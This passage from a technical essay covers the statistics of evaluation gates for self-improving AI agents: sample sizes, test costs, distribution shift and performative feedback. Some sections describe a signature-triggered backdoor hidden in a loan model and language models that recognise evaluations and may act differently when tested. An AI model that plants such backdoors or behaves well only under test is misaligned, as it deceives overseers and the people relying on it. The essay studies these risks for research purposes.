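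The full formula also includes the two error rates. A gate at level $\alpha$ accepts the candidate if the measured gain is at least $z_\alpha$ standard errors above zero, a lead that a worthless candidate achieves with probability $\alpha$. For a power of $1-\beta$, the true gain has to lie another $z_\beta$ standard errors above that threshold. Setting $\mu=(z_\alpha+z_\beta)\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ and solving for $n$ gives

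$$n\approx\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\mu^2}.$$

On pass-or-fail tasks with a small gain, $\sigma^2$ is close to the share of tasks on which the two versions differ.

Suppose the tenth test in a run with a total error budget of 5% must detect a gain of 1 percentage point with 80% power. Under the schedule of Wu and colleagues, that test has a level of 0.05/110, or 0.045%, which gives $z_\alpha=3.32$. The 80% power gives $z_\beta=0.84$. If the versions differ on 10% of tasks, a paired test needs about 17,000 tasks, compared with about 6,200 at an ordinary 5% level.

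A gate that uses Hoeffding's bound needs far more. Wu and colleagues show that it reaches the required power if

$$n>\frac{2}{\mu^2}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\Big)^2,$$

which comes to about 327,000 tasks in this case. Most of the difference comes from the bound's worst-case allowance for noise, since these versions differ on only a tenth of tasks. For other gains, the numbers at the tenth test are:

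| True gain | Paired test | Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 700 | 13,000 |
| 2 points | 4,300 | 82,000 |
| 1 point | 17,000 | 327,000 |
| 0.5 points | 69,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.1 points | 1.7 million | 33 million |

The paired column assumes that the two versions differ on 10% of tasks, regardless of the gain. For the same gain, an edit that changes the results of fewer tasks takes fewer tasks to test. If an edit wins on 1% of tasks and loses on none, 12 straight wins are enough to accept it at the tenth test, and about 1,500 tasks give an 80% chance of getting them. Halving the gain of such an edit only doubles the number of tasks needed.

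### When the number of observations is capped

If the evaluator can't afford more tasks, the gate rejects more real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated the power for a simulated candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons and loses 45%, a gain of 0.10. The gate used a bet with a stake of 0.2 and at most 512 observations. They also worked out the highest power that any test could have with the same level and the same cap:

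| Test | Power of the bet | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| Any test at 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First test under the budget | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Tenth test under the budget | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth test under the budget | 1.0% | 4.0% |

The stake was a poor choice for this candidate, because a bet of 0.2 loses in the long run unless the gain exceeds about 0.1007. But a better bet could have raised the power at the tenth test to at most 14.6%. Reaching 80% power at that test would take about 1,700 observations. This helps explain why the budget reduced progress so much in the simulations with small gains. In one of them, separate tests accepted an average of 1.30 improvements per run, compared with 0.32 under the budget.

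Wu and colleagues also prove that some gates will accept only finitely many changes even if they run for ever. Their Proposition 1 requires the levels $\alpha_k$ to add up to at most $\delta$. It also requires a limit $C$ on how strong the evidence from one test can be. More exactly, there must be a reference distribution under which test $k$ passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$, and no result may be more than $C$ times as likely for the real candidate as under that reference. The real candidate then passes with probability at most $C\alpha_k$, and

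$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of acceptances}]\le\sum_k C\alpha_k\le C\delta .$$

If the expected number is finite, the chance of infinitely many acceptances is zero.

A gate that uses at most ten disagreements per candidate has $C=2^{10}$, so with $\delta$ at 5% it will accept at most 51 changes on average. In practice it would stop accepting changes much sooner, because from the seventh test onwards even ten wins out of ten would not be enough. With 512 observations per candidate, the limit $C\delta$ has 153 digits, which is too large to be useful for any real run.

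The simplest way to avoid the proposition's conclusion is to let later tests use more tasks. If the gains stay the same size, the number of tasks needed grows slowly. For a 1-point gain, the thousandth test needs about 38,000 tasks, little more than twice as many as the tenth. A gate that limits the false discovery rate, like TRUST, can also avoid the conclusion, because its levels can rise again after acceptances. The same is true of a gate that has a valid way to share evidence between candidates, or one whose measurements are precise enough that a single result can be overwhelming evidence. Restarting the error budget would also let acceptances continue, but the system would no longer have a guarantee that covers the whole run.

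### Near a perfect score

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, by Qianshu Cai and colleagues, examines a different limit, which depends on how well the agent already performs. A harness is the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Cai and colleagues split the effect of a change into what it gains on tasks the incumbent fails and what it does to tasks the incumbent solves:

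$$s(c')-s(c)=G+(1-Z)R\ \ge\ G-(1-Z)D.$$

$Z$ is the incumbent's failure rate, and $G$ is the part of the overall gain that comes from the tasks it failed. $R$ is the average change on the tasks it solved, and $D$ is the average size of those changes, ignoring their direction. Suppose the mathematics agent fails 40% of problems and an edit lets it solve a tenth of those, so $G$ is 4 points. If $D$ is 5 points on the other 60%, those changes lower the overall success rate by at most 3 points, which happens if they are all losses. The edit therefore gains at least 1 point overall.

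Their Two-Gate rule requires the estimated $G$ to reach a threshold $\tau$ and the estimated $D$ to stay within an allowance $\delta$ (here a limit on changes in performance, not an error probability). The threshold has to be high enough to cover the largest loss that the allowance permits, plus estimation error. As a result, when the error bounds hold, the rule can accept a change only if

$$s(c)<1-(1-Z)\delta-\varepsilon,$$

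where $\varepsilon$ covers part of the estimation error. With an allowance of 5 points and pass-or-fail tasks, the ceiling is 95.2% even if the measurements are perfect, and 93.3% if $\varepsilon$ is 2 points. An agent that scores 96% could gain at most 4 points by fixing every failure, but the rule deducts 4.8 points for possible losses, whether or not the candidate has any.

Cai and colleagues remove this ceiling with a second rule, Measured-margin, which deducts the candidate's own measured losses. An ordinary paired test of the overall score doesn't have the ceiling either. The ceiling comes from one cautious way of checking for losses, so an agent that reaches it may still be able to improve.

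The need for more evidence is harder to avoid. An agent with a score of $1-u$ can gain at most $u$, so the gains must shrink as it approaches 100%. Cai and colleagues construct cases in which any reliable test needs at least $Z/(10u)$ runs of the candidate on average when the candidate is worse. With $Z=20\%$ and $u=1$ point, that is only two runs, so the bound is useful for showing how the number of runs grows as $u$ shrinks, but not for estimating the number itself. They also show that, ignoring logarithms, it is enough for Measured-margin to use on the order of $1/u^2$ tasks and $1/u^2$ repeated runs per task. The total number of runs can grow faster than either, because the evaluator repeats the runs on every task.

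The number of tasks a pass-or-fail test needs grows more slowly when both versions score close to 100%, because they can differ on only a small share of tasks. Suppose the current agent scores 99% and a candidate scores 99.5%. At the tenth test, the evaluator needs about 3,000 tasks if the candidate passes everything the current agent passes, and about 10,000 if the two fail on entirely different tasks.

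Too little evidence can stop progress well below the ceiling. Cai and colleagues generated 288 edits to an agent that solves data-science coding problems, and the gate accepted two after testing on 48 tasks. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the edits met the target for gains and retained performance, depending on how the edits were generated. Those shares are very uncertain and probably include some lucky results, but extra runs on one rejected edit supported a gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks with 95% confidence. The original test of that edit had measured a contribution of 14.6 points from failed tasks, but the lower bound was 3.8 points and the rule required 5.

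### The price of a test

These numbers are far beyond normal research budgets for coding agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run of its self-modifying agent, with 80 rounds of changes, took about two weeks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) estimates that a full run of either its own method or the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $13,000, most of it for evaluation. Running 60 tasks costs about $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

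At the Sonnet price, running both versions on 17,000 tasks to confirm a single 1-point gain would cost about $210,000, 16 times as much as the whole run. There also aren't enough tasks, because SWE-bench Verified, the version these agents use, has only 500.

Tasks that take a person days or weeks are even scarcer. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), says that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting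 harder to measure. By then METR had added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

A strict gate can't accept a candidate on its long-task results alone if the test set has too few long tasks. At the tenth test under the budget, a candidate needs at least 12 wins, so if the test set has fewer than 12 very long tasks, no candidate can pass on those tasks alone.

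### The case that evaluation would slow an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, the research produces better systems, and progress becomes extremely fast. The argument that evaluation would slow it assumes that successive improvements get smaller, that smaller improvements need more evidence, and that testing them can't speed up as much as proposing improvements does.

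Genewein, Franklin and colleagues argue in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, that self-improvement might stall or degenerate if feedback and evaluation can't scale up equally fast. They consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers. Their main concern is test quality. Strong systems can exhaust a benchmark or exploit its bugs, and people may be unable to judge work that exceeds their own abilities. The sample-size problem would remain even if the tests were perfect.

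**Successive improvements within a single line of research often get smaller.** Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is closer to self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 recorded steps made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% per step. METR later had six AI models continue from record 78, with up to $10,000 per run. The best two gained about 1% and 1.5%, and the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

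The small gains may partly reflect the models' limited skill. Gains also don't have to shrink steadily, because a new approach can produce a large one. Among the changes that *Group-Evolving Agents* lists for its best coding agents, one raised the score by 22 points and another by 1 point. If the two versions get different results on 30% of tasks, confirming a 22-point gain at the tenth test takes only about 100 tasks.

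**Smaller improvements need more evidence.** The formula supports this, but the amount needed also depends on how noisy the measurements are. Speed is much easier to measure than success on varied tasks. If training times vary by 1% from run to run, about 35 runs of each version are enough to confirm a 1% speed-up at the tenth test. Each run takes under two minutes, so testing each version takes about an hour.

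Where a computer can score the results, the weakest premise is that testing can't speed up as much as proposing. Test tasks don't depend on each other, so an evaluator with enough computers can run all 17,000 at once and wait only as long as the slowest one takes. Faster chips and cheaper models also reduce the cost of testing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, more investment and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If testing received a constant share of that power and the computing each task needs didn't otherwise change, the smallest detectable gain would shrink to about a third of its size each year.

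In some domains, testing is already a small part of the work. In Wu and colleagues' image-classifier experiment, testing took seconds, while training the candidates took over an hour. If the two versions differed as little as they did in the second test, 25,000 images would be enough to detect a gain of about half a point at the tenth test.

Experiments that have to run for months are harder to speed up. Genewein and colleagues point out that even very fast artificial researchers would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments. Small experiments can stand in for large ones if they predict the results. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent they had evolved with one language model also outperformed the original agent with two other models, though the gain varied from 10 to 40.5 points. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the gain was 24 points on 50 tasks but 16.5 on the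 full set. Such results are good enough for choosing which candidates to test at full scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) proposes filtering candidates with even less compute, by scoring code edits before they run.

METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, a task that requires judgement, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that "self-improvement is only as real as its verification" and that people remain the last resort for checking open-ended research. Relying on people need not make progress slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. In its model, a self-improvement loop that involves many people can still have strong feedback if they evaluate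 and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and a highly autonomous loop has weak feedback if its outputs fail evaluation.

### A chain of shrinking gains

A toy model shows how much the cost of evidence could matter. Suppose each improvement speeds up the whole loop, including testing. The first multiplies the speed by a factor $F$, the second by $F^{1/2}$, the third by $F^{1/3}$ and so on. On a logarithmic scale, the $n$th gain is $1/n$ of the first. After $n$ improvements the speed is

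$$F^{\,1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1n}\approx \text{constant}\times n^{\ln F}.$$

If each step takes the same amount of work, the $n$th step takes time proportional to $n^{-\ln F}$. The total time for infinitely many steps is then finite if $\ln F > 1$, or $F > e \approx 2.7$. In that case the speed grows without limit in a finite time, as in a mathematical explosion, but a real system would reach physical limits first.

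If the evidence needed grows as one over the square of the gain, the $n$th test takes $n^2$ times as much work as the first. Each step now takes a time proportional to $n^{2-\ln F}$, and the total is finite only if $\ln F>3$:

| Work needed for the $n$th test | Speed-up from the first improvement needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| The same as for the first | more than 2.7 times |
| $n$ times as much | more than 7.4 times |
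| $n^2$ times as much | more than 20 times |

The middle row applies to changes that cause almost no losses. An error budget adds only a logarithmic factor, which leaves these thresholds unchanged.

The amount of testing work also matters when there is no explosion. If the first improvement doubles the speed, running the loop 100 times as long eventually multiplies its speed by about 33,000 when the testing work is constant, but only by 4 when the work grows as $n^2$.

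### Accepting errors and testing changes together

The model assumes that the system confirms every small gain separately. A system that allows some mistakes can improve much faster. Suppose half of all candidates raise the score by 1 point, the other half lower it by 1 point, and each differs from the incumbent on 10% of tasks. With 1,000 tasks per candidate, the greedy rule accepts 84% of the good candidates and 16% of the bad ones, and gains an average of 0.34 points per candidate. The strict gate gains an average of 0.40 points but uses 17,000 tasks per candidate. For the same total number of tasks, the greedy rule makes about 15 times as much progress.

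This advantage depends on the quality of the proposals. If fewer than 16% of the proposals were good, the greedy rule would make the agent worse overall. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a compromise. In Wu and colleagues' simulations with small gains, it accepted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000.

The system could also test many small changes together. In the toy model, improvements $n+1$ to $2n$ are together worth about 0.69 of the first improvement, however large $n$ is. Testing each bundle therefore takes roughly the same amount of evidence, provided the noise in the comparison stays bounded. If each proposal takes a fixed amount of work, the threshold for an explosion returns to 2.7.

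Bundling only works if the untested changes help on average. The test also can't show which changes in a bundle of a thousand are useful and which are harmful. If engineers found a rare fault after the bundle had passed, they would have to search a thousand changes for its cause.

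## Behaviour outside the tested distribution

Using more test tasks makes a gate surer of its result, but only for tasks of the kind it samples. Let $d(x)=r(c',x)-r(c,x)$ be the candidate's lead over the incumbent on task $x$. When a candidate passes a superiority test, the evidence supports one statement about the tested distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[d(x)]>0.$$

The candidate's higher average score on tasks drawn from $P$ doesn't show that it is better at other kinds of task. Even among school mathematics problems, the agent's new prompt may do worse on a particular problem, on geometry as a group, or in the one case where a wrong answer would do the most harm.

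### How much of a gain carries over

Let $Q$ be the distribution of tasks in real use. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of tasks:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tasks in common. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) gives a simple bound from earlier work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. A classifier's error rate under $Q$ is at most its error rate under $P$ plus this distance. In the same way, any average score between 0 and 1 can rise or fall by at most the distance. The candidate's score may fall by that much while the incumbent's rises by as much, so

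$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[d]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[d]-2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

A gain of 2 points, measured at the lower confidence bound and not as the observed lead, is therefore safe only if the distance is below 1%. In the worst case, 1% of the test tasks are ones that only the candidate solves, and real use replaces them with tasks that only the incumbent solves. The gain then falls to zero.

Real distances are often much larger than 1%. If 5% of requests are of a kind missing from the test set, the distance is at least 5%, and the bound guarantees an improvement only for measured gains above 10 points. Even if the other 95% of requests match the tests exactly, a 5-point gain could become a loss in the worst case, since $0.95\times5-0.05\times100=-0.25$ points.

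The distance between two distributions is also hard to estimate from a finite sample and tends to be very large, according to *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021). Two samples of long written requests may share no requests even if they come from the same distribution, so comparing them directly would suggest a distance of 100%.

The bound is pessimistic because it makes no assumption about where the failures occur. Ben-David and colleagues developed a tighter one that compares the two distributions only by how often classifiers from a chosen family disagree on each. A gate compares just two versions, so it can use a simpler check. If both prompts give the same final answer to a problem, switching prompts doesn't change whether that answer is correct. So if their answers differ on 3% of real requests, the candidate's success rate in use is at most 3 percentage points lower than the incumbent's.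 The evaluator can measure how often the answers differ without knowing the correct ones.

### Reweighting the test tasks

A designer who knows how real use differs from the test set can correct for it by giving each test task a weight. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the probabilities of task $x$ in the tests and in real use, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[d(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,d(x)\right].$$

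Suppose the agent's test set is mostly algebra, while its users ask about algebra and geometry equally often:

| | Share of tests | Share of real use | Weight | Candidate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 80% | 50% | 0.625 | +5 points |
| Geometry | 20% | 50% | 2.5 | −6 points |

The candidate gains 2.8 points on the test set but loses half a point in real use. Reweighting the test problems to match real use makes the estimate noisier, because a few geometry problems get much of the weight. If individual results are equally noisy in both subjects, 2,000 weighted test problems give about as precise an estimate as 1,280 problems drawn from real use.

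The calculation depends on knowing the real shares, and the test set has to include every category that occurs in use, because no weight can make up for missing trigonometry problems. Problems within a category must also be alike in testing and in use, and have the same correct answers. An agent that answers tax questions might receive the same questions next year, when a change in the law has made some of the old answers wrong. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that matching the inputs may not be enough for this reason, and that checking whether the correct answers have changed usually takes some labelled examples from the new setting. According to *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018), no error bound is possible in general without some restriction on how the two settings differ.

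The policy-improvement method of Thomas and colleagues could reweight its records exactly because the probability of each action was known under both policies. The same reweighting can't be done for what an agent's users will ask next year, because nobody knows how probable each request will be.

If the designer knows the categories but not their shares, the gate can require a gain in each category, so the average rises for any mix of them. This requires many more tasks than testing the average alone. Dividing 2,000 tasks among 20 categories leaves 100 for each, and if each separate test has 80% power, a candidate that improves every category passes all 20 tests only about 1% of the time.

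### Losses that a fix can hide

A gate can also check whether a change damages specific things the agent already did well. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that write rules for their own behaviour. When an agent's scores stall or fall during a task, it writes a rule meant to prevent the failure. Where possible, a gate outside the agent's control then reruns up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones, which include measures the agent had scored well on. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the gate keeps the rule if the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score in any rerun session falls by 0.05 or more.

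Over 16 runs with four language models, the agents proposed 2,306 rules. The gate rejected 383 of them based on reruns, and 211 of those (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them while harming protected behaviour. In one case the task-completion score fell by 0.60. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211.

Tayebati and colleagues point out that the gate must have missed other side effects, because each check covered at most two protected sessions. But the 211 may also include false alarms. The gate chose sessions by their old scores and then compared each new run with those same scores, so even a useless rule could seem to fix a failure and harm protected behaviour. *PRECEPT* avoids this bias by running both versions again. Nobody repeated the reruns to see how often the verdict would change.

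Rules that passed individually could also do harm together. On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve using apps, the agent based on GPT-5.6-Luna began 1.7 points ahead of an agent without the system. By the last quarter of the run it was 1.6 points behind, and the number of active rules had grown from 13 to 70. The rules may have conflicted, or the growing amount of text may have distracted the model. A second check retested all the rules together, but only on recorded failures, and it reacted only if a score on one of those failures fell by at least 0.05.

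The run that declined was one of five with enough data to show a trend, and three of the others improved or held steady as rules accumulated. With five trends to examine, a p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence of a real decline. Agents with the gate scored higher than those without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain.

A change can also take effect in situations its test never covered. Chen and colleagues describe how information that was harmless in one conversation can become a lasting memory and later a workflow rule, gaining authority at each step. A test in the original conversation would not show what the rule does elsewhere.

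### Equal scores and different behaviour

Two versions can score the same on the tested distribution but behave quite differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The held-out score then can't determine which of these models the process returns.

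One example is a standard epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long a person stays infectious. With $\beta=0.5$ per day and $D=4$ days, the growth rate is 0.25 per day. It is also 0.25 with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=20$. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second 53%.

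The same thing happens in neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard ImageNet test, accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test barely predicted its score on the altered images.

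Similar differences appeared in medical software. Ten networks trained to detect eye disease from retinal photographs differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten classifiers of skin conditions differed more within some skin types than overall, although sampling noise could explain most of that.

These experiments used older networks, but the logic applies to any gate that relies on scores. If two candidates tie on the test, their scores give no basis for choosing the one that works better elsewhere. Such differences could add up in a self-improving system. Suppose each accepted change also moves some untested skill up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 25 changes, the total movement has a standard deviation of 10 points, even if every change improved the tested score.

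D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for each behaviour that matters. A test on pixelated photographs would have revealed differences among the 50 classifiers. Each test extends the tested distribution, but only to conditions somebody thought to include.

### Planted behaviour that queries can't find

Extra tests may not help if somebody has deliberately hidden the behaviour. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company wants to be able to get any application approved, but the bank will test the model before using it.

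The company can add a check based on a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the least significant digits of the figures in an application contain a valid signature for the rest of the application, the model gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. A customer who pays the company learns which of these digits to change.

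Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method of querying the original and altered models will find an input on which they differ without the key, because finding one would require forging a signature. If a random application has a valid signature with probability $2^{-128}$, a trillion random tests have a chance of about $3\times10^{-27}$ of finding one. The rule of three correctly shows that such inputs are rare in the tested distribution, but anyone with the key can produce them at will.

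The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but building one requires a malicious trainer. An accidental fault has no secret key to hide it. The theorem matters for a self-improving system if the proposer writes code or trains networks and the designer can't trust its intentions. A reviewer who reads the code might notice a signature check that no query would reveal. But for two simple types of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. They doubt that poisoning the training data, a more familiar way to plant a backdoor, can hide one as well.

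Removing a backdoor may be possible without finding it. One method adds random noise to each input to destroy the signature that triggers the backdoor, but the user needs to know roughly how large the hidden changes to the input are. Further training on clean data isn't reliable, because a signature-based backdoor can survive it.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from real work can behave differently in each. Suppose a candidate checks its answers carefully only when it recognises a test, and scores 5 points higher on the test as a result. It would have no advantage in real use, and adding more test problems would only make the gate's estimate of the 5-point gain more precise.

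When asked, current models can often tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

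These scores also show how far apart the two sets of transcripts are, because no detector can separate two distributions better than their total variation distance allows:

$$\mathrm{TV}\ \ge\ 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}.$$

An AUROC of 0.76 implies a distance of at least 31%, and 0.89 implies at least 53%. Above 50%, the transfer bound guarantees nothing, because no gain can exceed 100 points. Part of the distance comes from the answers in the transcripts, which different models wrote, so the tasks alone may be closer together.

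*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Li et al., 2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information needed to recognise a test is present inside the models. The study did not measure whether models recognise tests unprompted, or whether and how they act on this information.

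Anthropic tested how recognising a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. Suppressing them modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on most other evaluations, according to a company passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be somewhat easier to misuse than its test results indicate. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with real requests.

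Developers also count how often a model mentions being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more than earlier models. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in real use, but not in one that tested attempts to bypass its safeguards. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5's awareness is "not always verbalized". In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

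More realistic tests would help, and an evaluator could draw some from real requests. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that some recognition of tests may be unavoidable. Many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, so a model given such a job has good reason to suspect a test.

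### Mistakes in the test itself

A test can also reward unintended solutions to the tasks it contains. BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on it from 83.97% to 83.73%, after a better detection method found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. In a version with several agents working together, the same method flagged 11 solutions. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those questions, eight of the 11 answers were still correct.

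A correction of 0.24 points is small, but it matters if a strict gate is testing for gains of half a point. Errors in the answer key matter most when an agent is close to a perfect score. Suppose 4% of the listed answers are wrong. An agent that solves every problem correctly scores 96%, so a candidate that scores 98% must be matching some of the key's wrong answers. With enough test problems, a gate would accept that candidate at a high confidence level.

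### What a proof would cover

A gate that requires proof can reject a candidate without finding the input on which it fails. The altered loan model gives different answers from the original on some applications, so the statement that the two always agree is false, and a sound proof system with true axioms can't prove it. The gate therefore rejects the model even if nobody discovers the secret key. A candidate also can't pass by behaving better while the prover examines it, because the proof is about its code and doesn't depend on a trial run.

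This protection depends on proving a statement about every input. The Gödel machine normally compares expected rewards, and if its axioms give signed applications a negligible probability, the backdoor barely changes the expected reward. The machine could then accept the altered model for a small gain in speed. If a customer has bought the key, the axiom about probabilities is false and the proof doesn't apply to the bank's real situation.

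## Accepted changes that alter the conditions of their own test

An update that passed its test can change the tasks that the agent receives afterwards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes changes in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. As a contrast, it gives the example of a crash predictor trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, a change that the predictor did not cause. But if the predictor warns drivers and they brake in time, crashes become rarer, which is a self-induced shift that the designers wanted.

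Let $P_c$ be the distribution of tasks on a given date if version $c$ is in use. The self-induced shift from replacing $c$ with $c'$ is the difference between $P_c$ and $P_{c'}$ on the same date. Comparing tasks before and after an update doesn't measure this shift, because other things may also have changed.

An edit can change what work the agent gets. If it makes a coding agent more reliable on short repairs, the operator may start giving the agent overnight projects that no test covered. An agent that picks its own jobs from a queue can cause a similar shift without the operator, for example if the edit makes it take the hardest job first.

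People and other programs also react to an accepted change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as risky. The bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. Applicants may also change the details the model uses.

A version can also write the memory or data that later versions learn from. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) reviews research showing that models trained only on earlier models' output lose variety and rare cases, and that keeping real data in the training set limits the loss. Suppose each version estimates a normal distribution from 100 samples produced by the previous one, using the average squared deviation from the sample mean as the variance. Each estimate is on average 99% of the previous variance, so after 100 versions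 the variance is on average 37% of the original. If a gate drew its test tasks from these samples, fewer and fewer of the tasks would be unusual.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues study models whose predictions influence what they predict. Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. They call this map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

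$$W_1(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2 .$$

$W_1$ is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If every journey takes three minutes longer, $W_1$ between the old and new distributions of journey times is three minutes. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

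Their main theorem requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least $\gamma$, and whose slope changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the parameters or the data change. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the distance from it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\geq\gamma/\beta$, retraining can fail to converge.

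For a model that predicts one number and minimises squared error, $\beta=\gamma$, so the limit is 1. Suppose an app predicts that crossing a bridge takes $\theta$ minutes, and drivers avoid the bridge when the prediction is long. In one city the actual time averages $60-0.5\theta$ minutes, and in another, where drivers react more strongly, $100-1.5\theta$. The stable prediction is 40 minutes in both. If each app starts at 36 minutes and retrains on the latest journeys, its predictions are:

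| Retraining round | Sensitivity 0.5 | Sensitivity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 42 | 46 |
| 2 | 39 | 31 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 53.5 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 40.1 | 70.4 |

Each round halves the error in the first city and multiplies it by 1.5 in the second. In the sixth round, the second city's formula gives a negative time, so the model is no longer valid by then.

The theorem doesn't carry over directly to large neural networks, because their training losses rarely curve upwards everywhere. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of how differently two networks predict, since networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters.

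A stable model may not have the lowest error. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, and a confident prediction makes the predicted outcome more likely. With one choice of numbers, the stable model predicts 75% and the outcome happens 75% of the time, for an average squared error of 0.188. A model that predicts 83% overestimates the frequency, which is then 77%, but its error is lower, at 0.183, because its prediction makes the outcome easier to predict.

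### Learners that profit from changing their inputs

Krueger and colleagues built two small problems to test when learning algorithms will improve their later results by changing their inputs, an option the algorithms are supposed to ignore.

In one problem, the task is to predict two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the other's randomness on the next step. In the other problem, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but reduces the next step's reward by a full point. The agent's learning rule counts only the present reward, so the agent should defect.

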